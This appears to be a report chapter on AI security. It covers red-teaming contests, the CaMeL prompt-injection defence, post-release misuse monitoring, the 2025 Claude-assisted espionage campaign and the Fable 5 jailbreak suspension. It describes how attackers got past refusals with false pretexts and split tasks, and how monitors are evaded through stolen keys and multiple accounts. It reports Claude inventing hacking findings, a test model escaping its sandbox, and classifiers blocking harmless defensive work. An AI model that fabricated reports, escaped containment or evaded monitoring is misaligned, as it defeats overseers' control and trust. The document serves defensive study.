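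The contest also showed that attacks that work on a well-defended model often work on others, which a company testing only its own models would miss. Contestants found 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and these succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with only small changes of wording, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore do well by studying the best-defended model and using what works there against other models.

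Machines now find more attacks than people do. OpenAI recreated the contest's scenarios and found that GPT-Red could break GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. This probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many attempts each side made. The contestants' most successful strategy was also to imitate a model's reasoning, but only 4.3% of these attempts worked, while GPT-Red made a similar idea far more reliable.

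Human testers remain useful because, unlike automated attackers, they are not trained by a developer and may find attacks that the automated ones miss. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, notes that attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to repeat themselves, and that researchers try to correct this by rewarding differences in wording. It also describes pairing such attackers with adversarial training as common industry practice. If the attacker has a blind spot, the model trained on its attacks will probably share it, and the developer's own tests may not reveal it.

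Gray Swan shares contest results with developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier challenge in which successful attacks went into benchmarks and live leaderboards. In the later contest, each company received its own results, and the British and American government institutes received the full set. Gray Swan had held six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection AI.

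On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, the website that hosts the contests, redesigned for agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the first challenge offered $300,000, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. Contestants attacked agents running in the software that companies use in their products, which makes the test more realistic than the earlier contest, which used prepared conversations.

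That realism makes human attackers harder to find. The best performer on the original Arena was a Melbourne lawyer with a talent for tricking chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking an agent now takes much more technical skill, so fewer people are both able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges and training certificates to maintain the number of skilled attackers. If this effort fails, developers will depend more heavily on automated attackers they have built themselves.

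### CaMeL and the case for leaving the cycle

In their programmes, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mainly try to make a model better at resisting injections. Supporters of security by design would rather limit what a fooled model can do, and they have a strong case. An injection can take any form, so no company can train on them all, and Shi and colleagues admit that they cannot quantify how well their training protects against unknown attacks. Even a low success rate produces many victims when an attacker can send one email to a million people. A limit enforced by ordinary code does not depend on whether the model recognises the attack.

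Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, similarly conclude from the contest that training models is not enough. They call for designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Four of them also worked on the Gemini report. CaMeL extends a proposal by Simon Willison to divide an agent between two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains how it works:

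1. A privileged model receives the user's request, and no untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes all the calls to tools.
3. When the plan needs something from an email or web page, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return the information that the plan asks for.
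4. The interpreter labels each piece of information with its source and with the people who may read it. The labels are the "capabilities" in the name.
5. Before each call to a tool, a policy checks the action, the information it would use and the labels, and allows or denies the call.

In Ana's case, the plan would be to fetch the unread messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and show her the summary. The bakery's sentence reaches only the quarantined model. It cannot add an entry to the calendar, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model cannot call tools.

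Separating the models is not enough for every task. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send a guest list to the address in Ben's latest email. The plan legitimately includes sending a message, but the address comes from untrusted text. If an injection makes the quarantined model return a different address, the interpreter will send the list to a stranger. The labels record that the address came from an email and who may read the guest list, so a policy can block the message if the recipient is not one of those people.

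*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues used, and completes a comparable share of ordinary tasks. The security score is weak evidence on its own because AgentDojo's standard attacks are static. A better reason for confidence is that an injection cannot add steps to a plan that is already fixed. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their experiments for this reason.

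The similar task score also obscures that CaMeL is less useful for certain kinds of work. Suppose a plumber emails Ana a list of things to arrange before he can start, and she asks the assistant to deal with it. An ordinary agent can read the list and work through it. CaMeL's planner cannot see the email, so the agent can take only the steps the plan already allowed for. Somebody also has to write policies that allow legitimate actions and block dangerous ones.

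The guarantee does not cover other harms. The bakery's email could still make the quarantined model write a false summary, and Ana would read it, because showing her a summary is allowed. A policy that is too loose will allow a harmful call. CaMeL also does not protect against a user who wants the agent to do harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also argues that several features of Python make programs hard to analyse in advance, which prevents strong guarantees about where information flows.

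Researchers are still extending CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* adds a way to verify plans in advance, using a logic that can express rules about the order of events. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts CaMeL to groups of agents, where an injection stored in a database can pass from the agent that reads it to the agent that coordinates the work. CaMeL treats the injected text as untrusted at both agents.

### Design limits in products

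By late 2026 parts of this approach had reached ordinary users, though it is unclear whether any company had put the full CaMeL design into a product. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some attacks will succeed. It compares an agent to a customer service worker, whose employer expects some customers to lie and so limits the refunds the worker can give. The comparison fits recent attacks, which increasingly resemble the deceptions fraudsters use on people. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss these attacks, because detecting one is as hard as detecting a lie.

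OpenAI looks for places where untrusted text could lead to a dangerous action, such as sending information to a third party. One resulting safeguard, Safe Url, checks whether a link would carry information the assistant learned in the conversation. If so, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm or blocks the link. OpenAI promises only that the agent will not quietly leak a user's data through the web address itself, not that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

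Lockdown Mode goes further by limiting the requests ChatGPT can send to outside servers. OpenAI introduced it as an optional setting for people at higher risk and extended it to personal accounts in June 2026. Willison (2026) welcomed it, but quoted OpenAI's warning that injected text could still affect the accuracy of an answer. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that in November researchers bypassed Lockdown Mode and gained access to a user's entire chat history, and that OpenAI had to patch it. Schell's tiger teams had similarly broken through the security controls in Multics.

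### Generality and guarantees

Repeatedly repairing an agent keeps it general, so it can still do jobs like the plumber's list, where the user wants it to act on what somebody else has written. But attackers exploit the same ability, and Shi and colleagues found that Gemini models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. The developer has to teach the model which instructions in an email the user would want it to follow, and can never check every case.

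A design guarantee doesn't depend on that judgement, but it covers only what its rules can express. For example, a rule can stop an agent from sending a guest list to strangers, but it can't detect a misleading summary. The guarantee is most valuable when the worst outcome is a specific action, such as making a payment or leaking a file, and least valuable when the user mainly relies on what the agent writes.

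Repairs also differ in how long they last. Retraining lowers the success rate of known attacks, but nobody can count the attacks that remain. Once somebody has found a gap in an interpreter or a policy, programmers can often close it permanently. Each new tool needs its own policies, so designers have to keep working too, but on a smaller and better-defined problem.

Shi and colleagues want to combine the approaches by putting a system like CaMeL around a model trained on attacks. The training would still matter because the quarantined model has to read whatever the attacker sends, and the user may believe the model's output.

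## Finding misuse after release

Some attacks will still work on a released model, however carefully its developer tests it and limits what it can do. Developers therefore also look for misuse and failed safeguards by watching how people use the model, which is called post-deployment monitoring. Monitoring staff can see what real attackers ask for, which a red team has to guess, but they often see it only after the model has helped the attacker.

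### What a developer can see

When people use a model through its developer's own service, the developer can screen their prompts and the model's answers as they arrive. It can also log them and search the logs later for patterns that no single conversation reveals. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI uses customers' prompts to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse, relying on both automated systems and human reviewers. By November 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its models across most external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

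Such logs can reveal a lot about the people misusing a model. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers who used Claude. Anthropic worked out that two of them were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, and that one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a security company.

Developers have a much harder time seeing what happens outside their services. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models. If the operators had written those reports themselves, OpenAI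 would have known much less about the campaign. A developer cannot see what people do with an open-weight model they run on their own computers.

### From a flag to a repair

OpenAI has a standard plan for safety incidents, which Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* summarises. Together with the cases that developers have published, it suggests the following path:

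1. **Flag.** An automated monitor, an employee or a user draws attention to something suspicious. Outside researchers also report weaknesses.
2. **Triage.** Staff, often with help from AI, decide whether the activity is harmful and how urgent it is.
3. **Investigation.** They search for related conversations and accounts, and try to establish the cause and the damage.
4. **Containment.** The developer closes accounts, warns victims and passes information to other companies and governments.
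5. **Repair.** Engineers use the case to retrain a classifier, add a monitoring rule or restrict access to a capability.

An investigation can uncover far more than the activity first flagged. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that started with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake research institute. The institute's website contained copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia.

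Closing accounts does not achieve much by itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that came back after an earlier ban. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the operators it banned in October 2026 had connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location. A repair to the safeguards has a better chance of lasting, because it also affects attackers who have opened new accounts or whom the developer has never noticed.

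### False alarms and staged review

Most requests are harmless, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be right. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person about 840 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work.

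It would be unreasonable to ban everyone the monitor flags, so developers review the flags in stages, much as Anthropic's two-stage classifiers do, and save their most expensive checks for last. The table shows the effect of further checks that are as accurate as the monitor and make their mistakes independently.

| Number of checks | Harmful requests still flagged | Harmless requests still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
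|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 2 | 98 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 97 | 1 | 99% |

After the second check, a person could review the remaining 198 flags in less than 17 hours. Each check misses a few harmful requests, but the loss is small compared with the work saved.

However, it is optimistic to assume that the checks are independent. A professional hired to test a company's network makes much the same requests as a criminal, so every check may mistake one for the other. If the second check cleared only 90% of the false alarms, about 1,000 would remain and 9% of the flags would be correct.

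Combining evidence from many requests can help more than judging each request more accurately. With the same monitor, a harmless customer who sends 100 requests gets one flag on average. If the errors were independent, such a customer would get ten or more flags less than once in ten million times. Suppose an attacker disguises harmful requests so well that the monitor catches only 20% of them. After 100 such requests, the attacker has at least ten flags 99.8% of the time. The monitor can therefore find nearly every attacker who sends this many requests from one account, even though it misses most of the requests. An attacker who spread the same requests over ten accounts would average only two flags on each.

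OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company protects models from training to public release. Once a model is released, classifiers block some requests immediately, and AI agents and human reviewers later search for people involved in cyberattacks, biological misuse or distillation. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI sees an advantage in this later search because it can gather evidence across several accounts. OpenAI also offers its strongest cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to vetted defenders and researchers, which should leave fewer suspicious users to investigate. The published accounts give no detection rates or numbers of false alarms, so outsiders can't put real figures into the calculations above.

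### The espionage campaign of September 2025

The best-known case of misuse caught after release is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. The hackers used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, describes how the hackers worked.

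The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and got past its refusal training in two ways. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing clients' defences. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs for separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and no copy was given the wider purpose.

The human operators chose the targets and made the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to breaking in and which data to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently.

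Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests, which at peak times arrived several times a second. Nobody can type that fast, so this is good evidence that software was sending them. It is much weaker evidence for a percentage, because hacking work has no natural unit. Anthropic could also see only the hackers' use of Claude, so its figure for human effort can't properly account for the time they spent building their software or for anything they did with other tools.

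Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting stolen passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check its results, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long, but does not explain which signal revealed it or how long the hackers had been active by then. Over the next ten days its staff traced the operation, closed accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. They used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Anthropic then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, began prototyping a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier, and developed new ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts or targets.

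Several security specialists doubted parts of this account. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Dan Tentler of the Phobos Group, another security firm, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of AI models than everyone else.

Zugec's objection is hard to answer from what Anthropic published. The 2025 report contains no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own systems. It also argues that the abilities the hackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to make those abilities sound impressive. Tentler's doubt is less persuasive. Anthropic reports frequent errors and only a few successes among about 30 targets, and the hackers relied mostly on ordinary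 open-source tools. That performance is believable, even if the 80% to 90% figure is too precise.

### The threat reports of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report answers some of the criticism. It provides indicators of compromise for several cases. It also links a Russian espionage group to attacks on guests using hotel wifi, and Microsoft had already described the same method in July. Readers therefore no longer have to rely on Anthropic alone for everything, though this does not confirm the 2025 figures.

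The report covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic found that the way of working it had described in November 2025 had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, including criminals and a lone political activist. The Russian group had automated its response to defenders, using AI agents to modify and rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, until the product no longer recognised it. The hackers from Hunan targeted about fifty organisations and searched continuously for software flaws. One part of that search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month.

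Attackers have also used stolen API keys to hide from monitoring. An API key is a secret code that businesses use to connect their software to an AI model, and it identifies the customer and determines who pays. Criminals affiliated with ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activist used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the rightful owners'.

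Persistent attackers are harder to detect when they use stolen API keys, because their harmful requests are mixed in with a real customer's ordinary ones. A company that makes thousands of requests a day will trigger some false flags anyway, so a few real ones may not stand out. Closing the account would also punish the customer whose key was stolen.

OpenAI's reports from 2026 deal more with propaganda and fraud, where AI has made less difference. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes two campaigns that OpenAI disclosed on 8 October. In the Latin American one, unsuspecting local employees did much of the published research, while the Russian operators used ChatGPT for tasks such as forging leaked documents. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

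In the other campaign, operators in Iran invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. OpenAI thought both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The earliest Iranian article dates from July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's disclosure, although the operators may not have used ChatGPT from the beginning.

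### What monitoring misses

The hackers of 2025 showed how to split harmful work into requests that each look innocent. A monitor that judges one request at a time is unlikely to catch this, so the developer has to piece the requests back together from its logs. It can do that only if it keeps the logs and can tell which conversations belong together.

An attacker can also divide the work among different companies' models, so that no developer sees the whole operation. OpenAI reported in 2025 that attackers increasingly seemed to use several AI models. One group used ChatGPT to write prompts that were apparently meant for other companies' video generators. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation. Companies can reconstruct part of an operation by sharing what they find, but someone has to become suspicious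 first.

Better monitoring usually means less privacy. In the base-rate example, if people reviewed every flag from a single automated check, they would read about 100 innocent requests for each harmful one. Further automated checks reduce both the intrusion and the cost. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, the company monitors use "with privacy safeguards", and people who get round its rules may lose access. But an investigator cannot judge an ambiguous case without reading what the person wrote, and the details about the Hunan students show how much a developer can learn that way.

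Some business customers do not allow the developer to keep their data, often because it includes medical records, legal files or trade secrets. The developer can still run classifiers on their requests as they arrive, but cannot review them later. If staff discover a new kind of attack in September, they cannot check whether such a customer's account was involved in August, or piece together a campaign that lasted for weeks. The same privacy may protect a thief who steals the customer's key. A developer can insist on a minimum retention period, as Anthropic did with its 30-day rule for Claude Fable 5, but hackers could then steal the stored conversations.

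Nobody knows how much misuse escapes detection. Anthropic says it chose the cases in its 2026 report for being notable and new rather than typical, so their number is a poor guide to the total. If the number of detected cases fell, there might be less misuse, or attackers might have learned to hide it.

Developers could learn more by having red teams run realistic campaigns from ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring staff, and recording how many the staff catch. This would measure detection only for the kinds of campaign the red team thought of. Developers could also compare two separate searches, as biologists do to estimate animal populations. If monitoring finds 60 malicious groups, outside investigators find 20, and 12 groups appear on both lists, then monitoring has caught 60% of the outsiders' cases. If it catches the same share of all groups, there are about 100 in total.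 But groups that hide well from one search probably hide well from the other, so the true number would tend to be higher.

### Whether a caught case is a success

Each case in these reports can be read as a success for monitoring or as a failure of the safeguards that should have stopped the attacker earlier. Both readings are right for the 2025 campaign. Claude's refusal training failed, since the model did most of what the hackers asked. Monitoring did detect them, but only after they had broken into several organisations. Defence in depth assumes that some layers will fail, so one failure does not discredit the whole system, but monitoring did little for victims whose data the hackers had already copied.

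More useful questions are how far attackers get before the developer stops them and whether the same approach works again. The evidence on the second question is discouraging. Anthropic added the 2025 attack pattern to its safeguards, but over the following months it found many more attackers working in much the same way. These attackers may have got less help or lost their accounts sooner because of the changes, but the report doesn't include figures to show this.

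Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on some of its Claude models but none on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against it. Those safeguards may have deterred attackers. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, less than three months before the end of the period the report covers, and attackers who could get what they wanted from an older model had little reason to switch. Some may also have used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

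Developers could settle part of this by publishing, for every case, the time between the first harmful request and the first flag. In its account of the 2025 campaign, Anthropic says the investigation took ten days but doesn't say how long the hackers had been using Claude before it began.

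## The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Companies usually fix the weakness behind a jailbreak while the model stays in use. But in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department placed the model under export controls because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew it from every customer. The model returned on 1 July with a repaired classifier, after nearly three weeks of argument over how serious the jailbreak had been.

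### The launch and the tests before it

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing. Companies in this programme look for flaws in their own software before attackers find them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's classifiers would pass risky questions about cybersecurity, like those about biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

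Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tasks such as developing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the classifiers kept passing them to the older model. The safeguards were therefore supposed to remove nearly all of the new model's advantage for an attacker.

The US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The Next Web's *US government orders Anthropic to kill Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that an external bounty programme also produced none in over 1,000 hours.

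The testers did find lesser weaknesses. SC Media reports that Trajectory Labs put an early version of Fable's safeguards around Opus 4.8 and, after five days' work, still got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. AISI tested the launch version and needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes also worked when the model acted as an agent and took several harmful steps in a row. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes a launch-day post by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calling this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak.

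As Anthropic said, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. But AISI had tested the launch version for only two or three days, and had eventually found one in every system covered by its earlier trends report.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing Fable that week. Its researchers found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its classifiers should have stopped it from looking for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

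Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

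Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere.

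Under the letter, Americans could still use the models, but export law made it hard to offer them only to Americans. Giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, even if that person lives in the United States or works for the company. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

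The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the order most likely rested on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about sales of semiconductor equipment to China, but never one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls it the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the underlying powers were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

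### The safety margin

Anthropic's defence depends on how its cyber classifier treats requests that could come from either an attacker or a defender. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
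| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic calls the blocked requests in the third category, along with some benign ones, a safety margin. The company knows these requests are probably harmless but blocks them so that a small classifier failure will not expose anything dangerous.

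Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger, and the truly harmful ones score 70 or more. If the developer blocks everything from 70 upwards, a jailbreak that lowers every score by 20 lets through harmful requests that would have scored 70 to 89. If the developer blocks from 40 upwards, the same jailbreak lets through only requests that would have scored 40 to 59, all of them harmless. The 30 points between the two thresholds are the margin, but keeping it means blocking every harmless request that scores between 40 and 69, even when nobody is attacking.

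Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. On 30 June it classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor.

The margin works best against attacks that make a request look slightly safer than it is. An attack that makes a very dangerous request look entirely innocent could cross a margin of any width. AISI's jailbreak produced responses that Davies called malicious, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of everything reported so far as minor. Anthropic may mean that the answers were no more helpful than a weaker model's, but AISI's public description does not include that comparison.

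### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's best evidence is that less capable models could match Fable 5's results in Amazon's report. Several, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. If that is right, the reported results gave an attacker no uplift.

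Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to read the report, and she reached a similar view. She told The Atlantic that the testers had asked for help finding and patching bugs, and that Fable refused one form of the request and complied with another (reproduced in Willison, 2026). She called this "the model working as intended" for defence. Moussouris said that Anthropic was not paying her.

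Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, no company could release a new model. The government's treatment of GPT-5.5 supports this objection. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI had found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test. That is a much more complete failure of safeguards than anything in Amazon's report, yet the government did not put GPT-5.5 under export controls.

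The administration answered that the model's strength mattered more than the jailbreak's breadth. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. A partial jailbreak of a very capable model could do more damage than a complete jailbreak of a weaker one. By that standard, Anthropic's warning about the whole industry was too broad at first, since only models at the level of Mythos or above would have been affected. But competitors were not far behind. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

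David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, made the fullest public case for the order. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a real way past the guardrails separating Fable from the abilities of Mythos. Officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that a bypass giving people the use of a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Sacks added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

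Accounts differ on whether Amodei refused. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said that Anthropic's opening position was "no, we're not going to do anything". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

On either account, Anthropic was judging how serious a flaw in its own product was, in the week the product launched and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. That is a good reason for someone else to have the power to intervene. Anthropic agrees in principle that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a process based on technical facts.

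The technical disagreement is about the difference between what the bypass produced and what it might have produced. A request to look for flaws in code can be worded the same way whether the code contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only Mythos could find. In Anthropic's own scheme, helping with the first is low-risk and helping with the second is high-risk, so a technique that looks minor on one program could be serious on another. According to Moussouris, the testers had used deliberately insecure code, so it is not surprising that weaker models could also find flaws in it.

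Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Other safeguards might or might not have stopped the model from describing a more complex flaw. Trying the technique on software with known flaws that only Mythos can find could have settled the question.

The government has offered even less evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. S&P Global (2026), which reported the hearing, adds that the order did not go through interagency review and that Kessler said it did not need to.

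The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon at the time, after a dispute over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied any connection. If officials were already looking for a way to restrict Mythos, the order is weaker evidence of how dangerous they thought Amazon's technique was.

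### The repair

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. Nicholas Carlini, who had helped to break many of the published defences described earlier, was among those due to meet Commerce officials. According to Herrera and Nolan, press accounts said the government was insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No company could have met that demand. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had reached an impasse. The eventual repair addressed only Amazon's technique.

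Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in the report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The level of detail matters because attackers can keep trying.

The 99% figure comes from a static test of one known technique. Earlier research on rapid repairs suggests that retraining also protects against close variants, but Anthropic gave no figure for variants of Amazon's technique, or for attackers who study the new classifier and adapt. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler had attributed the government's risk assessments to CAISI, so this praise for the original version fits poorly with an emergency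 order, although strong safeguards can still have a gap that needs closing.

The repair also made the classifier flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users are told when this happens. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests were flagged, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 99% came from recognising the technique and how much from blocking more requests of every kind.

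### What defenders lost

Security professionals complained about both the shutdown and the classifiers. During the shutdown, more than 100 researchers objected publicly that it was hampering legitimate defensive work (Cyber Security News, 2026). Mythos 5 came back first, after a letter from Lutnick on 26 June let Anthropic restore it to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). For four days, some American organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while nobody could use Fable 5. This makes sense if the government trusted a list of approved users more than it trusted a classifier, but it did not help defenders who were not on the list.

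Complaints about the classifiers continued after the shutdown ended. Many users had already told Anthropic that Fable's launch safeguards were too broad, and the fix made them broader. Moussouris argued that every AI model needs to help defenders exactly as Fable had helped Amazon's researchers, because otherwise defence cannot keep up with attack.

David Bianco of Cisco's security research group uses the term "safety penalty" for the way guardrails can hinder defenders. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) names Fable as an example of a model with stronger cyber capabilities and tighter guardrails. His strongest example is a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under test escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When Hugging Face investigated, its usual commercial model refused to do the forensic work. The company switched to an open-weight model,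 which delayed its response. Bianco points out that attackers can choose a model that does not refuse, while many security teams lack the expertise to switch models during an emergency.

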